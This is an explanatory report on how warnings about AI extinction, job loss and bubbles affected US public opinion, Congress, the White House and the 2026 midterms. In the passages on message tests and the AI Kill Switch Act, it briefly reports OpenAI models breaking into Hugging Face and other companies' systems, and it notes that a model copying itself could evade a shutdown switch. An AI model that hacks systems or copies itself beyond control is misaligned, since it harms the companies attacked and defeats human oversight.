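*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as evidence that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes, more cautiously, told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks did "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the result as evidence about individuals but says it does not show how institutions divide their funding and regulatory attention. A Senate committee, for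 example, has a limited number of days for hearings, even if its members worry about many risks.

A smaller study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), also found that reading about AI catastrophe barely changed people's views on whether AI would replace human workers. The 97 participants, all in the United States, read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major societal harms. Afterward they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data on worker replacement were seven times more probable if the articles had no effect on those views than if they had one.

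The result for loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising given how much the participants had read about catastrophe. But Hou and colleagues compared the participants' answers only with their own earlier answers, not with those of a control group. They also asked different questions about loss of control and safety testing the second time, which may explain some of the apparent change.

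### Deadlines for job loss

People who warn about job losses from AI often give a date, as Amodei did in May 2025. Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether the date matters. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts. Each text described experts who expected AI to be able to replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses by a given year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the text.

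Nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three texts raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable. That is plausible, but a significant result for only one date doesn't show that the two dates had different effects, because one result could have fallen just above the significance threshold and the other just below it. How believable people find each date may also have changed since March 2024, when few people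 had seen an AI system do a day's work unaided.

Earlier research on automation is more encouraging for campaigners. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that workers change their policy preferences when they revise their estimate of how likely they are to lose their own job. A forecast about the whole economy may not change that estimate, because many people who expect mass job losses don't expect to lose their own.

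Another possibility is that people respond in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation, which made them less worried about employment. Some then wanted more government action and others less, depending on their prior beliefs. Menon and Zhang's average effect of zero on policy could conceal the same pattern.

### Which warning makes people want to act

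Extinction came last in two tests of willingness to act. In the first, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers, from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, wanted to find out how to mobilize the public on AI risk. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages from a set of 18 and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of six themes.

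This method ranks messages against one another without a control group, so a message's rank doesn't show whether it persuades anyone. It also relies on people knowing what would move them. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message about mental health lowered the average for its whole theme. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

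Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran the second test, a randomized trial of 3,467 British adults, in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the results on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. This ranking is compatible with that of Trippenbach and colleagues, who did not test an environmental message. Job loss ranked above extinction in both. More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines people who had read about different harms.

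According to the same post, no representative study of this kind exists for the United States. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal by Social Change Lab, had called for experiments in both countries, each comparing eight conditions. American voters might rank the harms differently, especially after a spring of disputes over data centers.

Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, has come closest to measuring how warnings about AI affect votes. Its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combined survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos and concluded that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. It gave no effect sizes. Its sample script warned that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and that corporations would keep the profits, then promised guaranteed work,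 health care and housing. Viewers could have been responding to fear for their jobs, resentment of corporations or the promises.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, objected that the 75% figure has no credible basis. A false claim can still win votes, so the objection does not undermine the measurement, but it does mean that an accurate warning might work less well. Blue Rose also found that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, but still ranked 29th of 39.

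The July break-ins may have made the extinction warning more persuasive. The research firm Engagious played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions as they listened. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), names no sponsor. In late July, the script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, and reported "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

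The comparison between July and August is suggestive but uncontrolled, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and added an admission that the risk sounded like science fiction. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, including mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. A campaign might therefore win support for safety rules without persuading people that extinction is likely.

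### The survey at Harvard

Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on March 11, 2026. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

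The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the shift, because attendees chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one to the middle of another. Of the 89, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. People who knew little about the subject moved most, with 9 of 15 raising their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

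Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys with the same wording. People who chose to attend may have been unusually open to the argument, or already so close to convinced that their opinions could not change much. About half of those present did not complete both surveys, and people who disliked the talk may have been less likely to answer the second.

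The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the six-point rise came from Soares's arguments. Some of it could have come from participants spending an hour thinking about extinction, or from their wanting to give the answer Soares hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. Soares co-wrote the study with Greg Kestin, who moderated the discussion. A better design would have been to offer the talk on two dates, randomly assign people to one of them, and use those waiting for the second talk as the control group.

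### From an experiment to a campaign

Outside an experiment, voters have to come across a warning before it can persuade them, and those with little interest in AI may never see one. A message that persuades paid participants can fail with the public if nobody shares it, and may reach far fewer people than a less persuasive message that spreads to millions.

Most of these studies exposed people to a message once and questioned them in the same session, so the effects they found could be gone within a week. Participants also usually heard only one side, whereas a candidate who warns about AI can expect opponents to talk about China, economic growth and cures for disease. Engagious did test an optimistic script, and participants found many of its claims about health and the economy hard to believe. But Engagious wrote both scripts and plainly favored the one about safety, so the industry's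 own advertising might be more convincing.

All of the research also predates September 2026. If Hoes and Gilardi repeated their experiments now, much of the control group would already have seen the extinction warning, which would make the headlines' effect look smaller. But the break-ins and other researchers' support for Coxon could make the same headlines more believable. The earlier results don't show which influence would be stronger.

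There is little evidence about which warning persuades best. Warnings about jobs ranked above warnings about extinction in both available rankings, but neither ranking shows how American voters respond to each warning compared with no warning. None of the experiments described above tested a warning about a financial bubble.

A more decisive experiment would randomly assign a representative sample of American voters to read either a text unrelated to AI or a warning about extinction, jobs, children's safety or corporate power. Each warning would need several versions, so that one badly written text could not make it seem ineffective. Another group would read about both extinction and jobs. Half of each group would then read a rebuttal. Researchers would ask participants how worried they were about each risk, where AI ranked among their priorities and which candidate they preferred, then repeat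 the questions a month later. They should also record whether people signed a real petition, as Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) did in an experiment on AI and automation with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 25% of the control group would sign the petition and a warning raised that to 28%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 3,400 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 20,000 in total. The group that read both warnings would provide the most direct test of whether fears about extinction and jobs compete. If its members worried about jobs as much as people who had read only the jobs warning, but ranked jobs lower among their priorities, the extinction warning would have made jobs less salient without reducing concern about them.

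## What Congress and the White House said and did

In 2026 members of Congress proposed bills to ban superintelligence, audit the frontier labs and require an off switch for the most powerful AI. None had become law by early December. The toughest federal action against a frontier lab was a June directive that took two Anthropic models offline. Officials issued it because of hacking, three months before Coxon resigned.

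### Statements before and after September 8

Axios reported that alarm in Washington had "gone bipartisan" by the afternoon after Coxon's posts, and named five members of Congress. SiliconANGLE quoted a sixth, Rep. Lori Trahan. The table compares their reactions with what they had said or done before.

| Member | Before September 8 | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Bernie Sanders, Vermont independent | Announced a bill to ban superintelligence on September 3 | Promised to introduce it soon and invited senators to a briefing |
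| Sen. Chris Murphy, Connecticut Democrat | Wrote on X in November 2025 that AI was "going to destroy us" unless regulation became a priority | Said AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first" |
| Rep. Ted Lieu, California Democrat | Signed the extinction statement in 2023, asked for evidence of harm in 2024 and introduced a shutdown bill in July 2026 | Asked Republicans to take up the shutdown bill |
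| Rep. Don Beyer, Virginia Democrat | Co-sponsored a 2023 bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons | Hoped the warnings would persuade his colleagues to act broadly and quickly |
| Rep. Lori Trahan, Massachusetts Democrat | Released a draft law on frontier labs in June 2026 | Said it was "past time" for Congress to do its job |
| Sen. Ted Cruz, Texas Republican | Championed a ten-year halt to state regulation of AI in 2025 | Called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed |

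Five of the six were repeating or extending an earlier position. Months before, Sanders had described a "very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet, in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. His Senate speech in February covered mass unemployment, inequality and existential risk together, according to Gairola (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech*. Lieu had changed his mind since 2024, but had already done so by July. After Coxon resigned, Lieu shared the posts and asked Republicans to support his existing bill, TheWrap reported.

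Cruz's statements shifted the most, but supporting guardrails in general does not commit him to voting for any particular bill. He chairs the Senate committee responsible for technology. Common Dreams quoted Paul Williams, a think tank director, who noted that the committee had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and wrote that its top priority was a bill on college sports.

House Speaker Mike Johnson took a position similar to Cruz's on September 13. He called AI a "top priority", wanted "some guardrails" and proposed one big meeting with industry leaders, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also said that nobody needed to panic and that the United States must not lose its edge over China. House members went home for the last part of September, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, criticized the break.

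Six members are too few to show how far opinion in Congress moved. Axios wrote that Coxon had stirred "countless members of Congress", but both attempts at an actual count came before September. Finding out whether more members are worried or the same ones have become more vocal would require repeating one of those counts with the same method.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on September 3 and released it on September 23. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relied heavily on the July break-ins. It also quoted the labs' past promises to stop development if their models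 became too dangerous to manage.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

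*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. It includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that only matches people AGI. The definition also covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, however well it does at other tasks.

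*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors' press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

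This objection is strong if the sponsors meant to leave existing AI alone. It is weaker against someone who wants to prevent recursive self-improvement, because that process begins with models that speed up research. Such a person would think a law that waited for superintelligence to appear would come too late. The bill still has drafting problems. It mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, and its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

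The think tank ITIF called the proposal a "profound mistake", arguing that China would keep developing AI and could gain a decisive lead. To address this concern, the sponsors would pursue agreements with other countries, but the American ban would not depend on reaching one.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Even so, it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). By November Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. He thought it might win some Republican votes in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Casar and Sanders would have to introduce one again in any case.

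Other members had proposed less drastic laws on loss of control. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Blumenthal was taking the warning more literally than he had at Altman's hearing in 2023. In 2026 Reps. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed that a federal standards agency monitor how companies use advanced AI for AI research, Hajdari reported. Under their bill, the agency would collect information about recursive self-improvement but not restrict it.

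### The AI Kill Switch Act

Rep. Ted Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its break-in. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), published by Lieu's office, presented the bill as a response to that incident, among others. But the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a drafting date of July 13, so the disclosure gave Lieu and Moran a better argument for a bill they had already written.

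The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off completely. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order any of these steps, depending on how serious the danger was. Developers would also have to report serious incidents and keep the records investigators would need. The bill would apply to companies generating at least $500 million a year, according to a summary from Ted Lieu's office (2026).

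The bill would give the government a legal power it lacks. But a switch works only while the developer controls every copy of the model, so it might not stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, endorsed the bill as a "great step" but said that preventing extinction would take more work. Moran argued for the bill by saying that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", so a member of Congress can support the bill without accepting the extinction warning or a slowdown.

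In August 2026, Ted Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill that year because models were already hacking other companies (Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Congress had not passed it by early December.

### Audits and the fight over state laws

The most detailed proposal came from Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had chaired the House task force on AI. They released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far. The draft would require frontier labs to hire outside auditors licensed by a federal agency. The auditors would assess whether a company was following its own safety policy and whether the policy was good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

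The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' advice. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final version would, a change that would bring the audits close to regulation.

Obernolte had changed his position more than Cruz had, and had done so before the break-ins. In 2024 he had played down the danger from the most capable models and opposed licensing them. His draft still would not require licenses for models, but licensed auditors would judge whether their developers were doing enough about catastrophic risk.

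In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how AI models are developed, though they could still regulate how people use them. Congress has been divided since 2025 over this kind of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year halt to state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Trump then tried to do something similar by executive order. A president can't cancel state laws alone, so his December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), created a task force to challenge them in court. Byron Donalds, then the favorite for the Republican nomination for governor of Florida, said he disagreed with Trump on preemption.

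Preemption matters to the extinction warning because states have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier safety laws by June 2026. If Congress preempted those laws and adopted weak audits, frontier labs could have fewer obligations than before. Supporters of the Obernolte–Trahan bill replied that the country needed a federal system quickly and that waiting for a Democratic Congress would waste time. Groups that favor AI safety rules, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, still opposed the draft.

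Party politics may have mattered more than either argument. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too. Some senior Republicans thought the preemption clause was too narrow.

Anthropic wrote a bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on October 16. Under the bill, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, The Next Web reported that month. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei had called for a slowdown in an essay a month earlier, so the draft disappointed people who had taken the essay as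 a guide to what Anthropic would accept in law.

### Bills on jobs, data centers and investment

Members of Congress also responded to fear of job loss with legislation, mostly to raise money or gather information. In November 2025 Hawley and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. By June 2026 Senator Ron Wyden had proposed a levy on technology companies to pay for programs for displaced workers, according to Transformer. Casar had proposed a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. The Obernolte–Trahan draft included research on AI's effects on the labor market. None of these measures would bar employers from replacing workers with AI.

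The data center bill that Sanders introduced in the spring with Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez responded to several fears. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reported that it would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed a law ensuring "the safety and prosperity of the American people". That law would have to protect working families, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity". The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws protecting people from existential risk. Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax data centers was simpler and did not address extinction.

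No bill described here would make AI companies disclose more about their debts, limit bank lending to them or forbid a government rescue. Some proposals could increase the public's exposure to a crash. In June Sanders introduced a bill to take 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a public wealth fund. The public would share the industry's profits if AI succeeded, but the fund would lose value if share prices collapsed. Trump administration officials had also reportedly discussed taking stakes in AI companies.

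Warnings about a financial bubble influenced these bills much less than warnings about existential risk and jobs. Members of Congress who were silent about a bubble may have been waiting until a crash made clear what needed fixing, or they may not have wanted to tell voters that their retirement savings were at risk.

### Trump's orders from 2025 to June 2026

Trump entered office opposed to AI safety rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among his achievements the removal of Biden's AI policies, a July 2025 plan to get rid of burdensome regulation, and the December order on state laws.

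Claude Mythos Preview complicated that policy in the spring of 2026. Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI in May but called it off at the last minute. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed a new version on June 2, less than two weeks later. Transformer reported that his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped revive the order, while David Sacks had tried to stop it.

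The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three main steps:

1. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers may let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners.
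3. The government and the developers choose the partners, which use the models to strengthen their own defenses.

Participation under Trump's executive order on AI is voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) called the order "narrowed" and noted that it did not compel companies to share information about their latest models. Under one clause, the section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory license or permit. The order contains nothing about extinction, loss of human control or unemployment.

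Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, nonetheless considered it a major win for officials worried about safety and a loss for Sacks's side. He thought the government was creating the procedures for a licensing system that a later president could make compulsory. Making it compulsory is possible but would require new legal authority.

Ten days later, on June 12, the administration did compel a company to act. The Commerce Department issued an export control directive, after which Anthropic's two most powerful models went offline. Lieu said officials thought the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. He used the case to argue for his own bill, because Commerce had improvised with a trade rule that allowed only inaction or a worldwide shutdown. The directive shows that the Trump administration was willing to stop a frontier model, but its stated reason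 was the fear that people would misuse the model and did not include the danger of AI acting on its own.

### Trump's response in September

Trump rejected the extinction warning after Coxon resigned. In Ireland on September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said some guardrails were possible but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He was mainly concerned about China, saying "whoever wins with AI wins." On September 21 he again dismissed predictions that AI would kill people, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026).

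The next day Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Datoc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* that the country would keep racing to lead the world in the technology.

On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). He signed the order after meeting technology executives, who signed a separate accord, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that his science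 adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

The new name makes official statements harder to interpret. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including ordinary chatbots, while researchers use the term for far more capable systems. The number of federal documents containing the phrase would rise sharply after September 29 even if nobody in the government had become more worried about extinction.

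### The talks with China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen in November. The September meeting produced the firmer commitments on paper. A White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that both governments confirmed the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

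The same fact sheet said that the two governments would use "super intelligence" to refer to AI, so the dialogue's name commits them to discuss AI and its risks generally, rather than specifically superintelligence in the researchers' sense. American officials played down what they had achieved. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reported "no specific new AI developments", and Trump said that he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Trump described the Justice Department as the main guardrail.

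In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They still disagreed about regulation. Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump warned it could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Washington had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

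Only an American official described the most specific result of the Shenzhen talks. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi both believed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

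The White House had already published a narrower agreement in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, but without a text it is unclear whether "involved" means a person must approve each attack or only supervise the system that chooses the targets.

### Whether the government changed its position

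People who see a real change can point to the June order, the new channel with China, and the directive that took Anthropic's models offline. In early 2025 the administration was removing AI rules, and by mid-2026 it was testing frontier models and had acted against two of them. But JB Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued the day after Coxon's posts that the only protections in the United States were "completely voluntary" and that no agency could investigate serious AI incidents.

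Branch overlooked the June directive and the state laws, but he was right that Congress had not set safety standards for frontier labs. The administration did change its policy on hacking, but it did so before the July break-ins and Coxon's resignation, so neither can explain the change. Trump's September statements on extinction moved in the opposite direction from those of Cruz and Johnson. The dialogue with China could eventually cover loss of control, though nothing the two governments published in September required it to.

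Trump sounded slightly more cautious on December 4. While explaining why he preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", he said that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported the remark two days later, when some agencies were still calling the technology AI.

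## The November 2026 midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures about them. No election result is equally clear evidence that fear of extinction, unemployment or a financial bubble changed anyone's vote.

Democrats won control of Congress, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. They took more than 40 House seats from Republicans and gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures. The country was a little more than four points more Democratic than public information had suggested, according to Yglesias (2026) in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*. In a year that favors Democrats this much, a group that backs them or attacks Republicans will have a good record whatever it says about AI.

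### The groups and their money

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes the main networks.

The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. A separate group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republicans friendly to the industry.

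Public First wants binding rules for frontier labs because it believes advanced AI could be catastrophic, and it supports candidates of both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's affiliated nonprofit, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the company barred the use of its money on elections. Such a gift can still free other donors' money for campaigns. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

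Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attack candidates they consider too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI company employees and teachers' unions. Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, helps lead Tomorrow Together. Gage calls both groups populist because they object much more to who controls AI than to the technology.

Published totals for the spending range from $43.3 million to $250 million because they count different things:

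- By mid-July, AI super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, WYSU (2026) reported, using figures from the research group OpenSecrets.
- By November 6 the total was $72.3 million, according to the Transformer tracker that Gage used. Committees favoring light regulation had spent $27.9 million, and those favoring safety rules or opposing the industry had spent $44.4 million.
- A tracker run by the writer Molly White put AI spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The two trackers probably classify some committees differently.
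- AI companies and their investors had put roughly $185 million into political committees, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*. That is money paid in, and committees need not spend it on races.
- White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, added cryptocurrency companies' spending to the AI industry's.

The largest figure is consistent with White's smaller one, because she puts cryptocurrency spending at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. All of these totals are far below the more than $400 million that Elon Musk contributed, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026).

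The $44.4 million is a poor measure of spending on the extinction warning, because it includes the populist groups and because about a third of it went to supporting Alex Bores, who lost a June congressional primary in Manhattan. Bores is a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier safety law. Stan reported that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. His defeat was the industry's most expensive victory, but he finished second to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

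After that race the two big networks grew cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Several observers told him the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Results in the contested races

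Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. In the most expensive, a Senate race in South Carolina, it backed the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline" during the race. Press reports put the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while federal filings showed $3.2 million by November 6. The network had just over $20 million left at the end of the year and said it was looking ahead to 2028.

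All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost: Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, and four House Republicans. All five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets also lost. Gage adds these up to a record of 11 for 11, but Husted is on both lists, so the groups had ten targets between them. A Democratic wave can help explain the defeats of the nine Republicans. It can't help explain the defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, but many things can decide a single House race.

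Public First's record is more informative because the network supported candidates of both parties while seeking the same rules for AI. Its Democrats tended to win and its Republicans tended to lose. Gage names four of the Democrats, who all won, and five of the Republicans, of whom only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida's 25th District, Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future.

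White's list of contested races leads to the same conclusion. By the morning after the election, news organizations had called 12 competitive races in which AI or cryptocurrency committees had spent money, and the side those committees backed had lost nine. White calls this a rout for the industries. But the Democrat won 11 of the 12 races, and the exception was Nebraska, where Ricketts beat an independent. The candidates' party was therefore a better predictor of the results than which side had the technology industry's money.

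### Win rates in safe seats

Political committees often advertise the percentage of their candidates who won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows what is wrong with this figure through the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI networks. An industry newsletter credited Fairshake with winning 86 of the 93 races it entered, or about 92%.

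White divided the races by how close forecasters expected them to be. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The favorites would have won without its help, so their wins are not evidence of whether its spending persuades voters. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it supporting candidates who lost.

White argues that spending on favorites can still reward members of Congress for their loyalty, and a committee with a reputation for winning can frighten other members. Both effects would appear in how members vote on bills, which a win rate doesn't measure.

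The AI networks' records had the same weakness. Before the general election, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. The network then put most of its roughly $10 million of general-election spending into safe seats. Its primary record was a poor guide to close races, where some of its candidates lost.

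Tomorrow Together's perfect record should be discounted, because the national mood was already hurting its six targets. If each had a 75% chance of losing without the group, and the races were independent, all six would lose about 18% of the time (0.75^6). The real chance would be higher, because a national wave hurts every Republican at once. At 90% each, a clean sweep would be more likely than not. The record is consistent with the advertising having worked or having had no effect.

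### The data center measures

Local ballot measures are better evidence because they concerned only data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the 41 measures by type.

| Outcome | Measures | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved limits or opposition | 27 | Five full bans, 12 partial bans, three six-month moratoriums, two zoning rules, two requirements for voter approval, one financial guarantee and two non-binding statements |
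| Voters rejected support for data centers | 13 | Seven non-binding statements, four rezonings, one change to permitted land use and one set of terms for negotiating with a developer |
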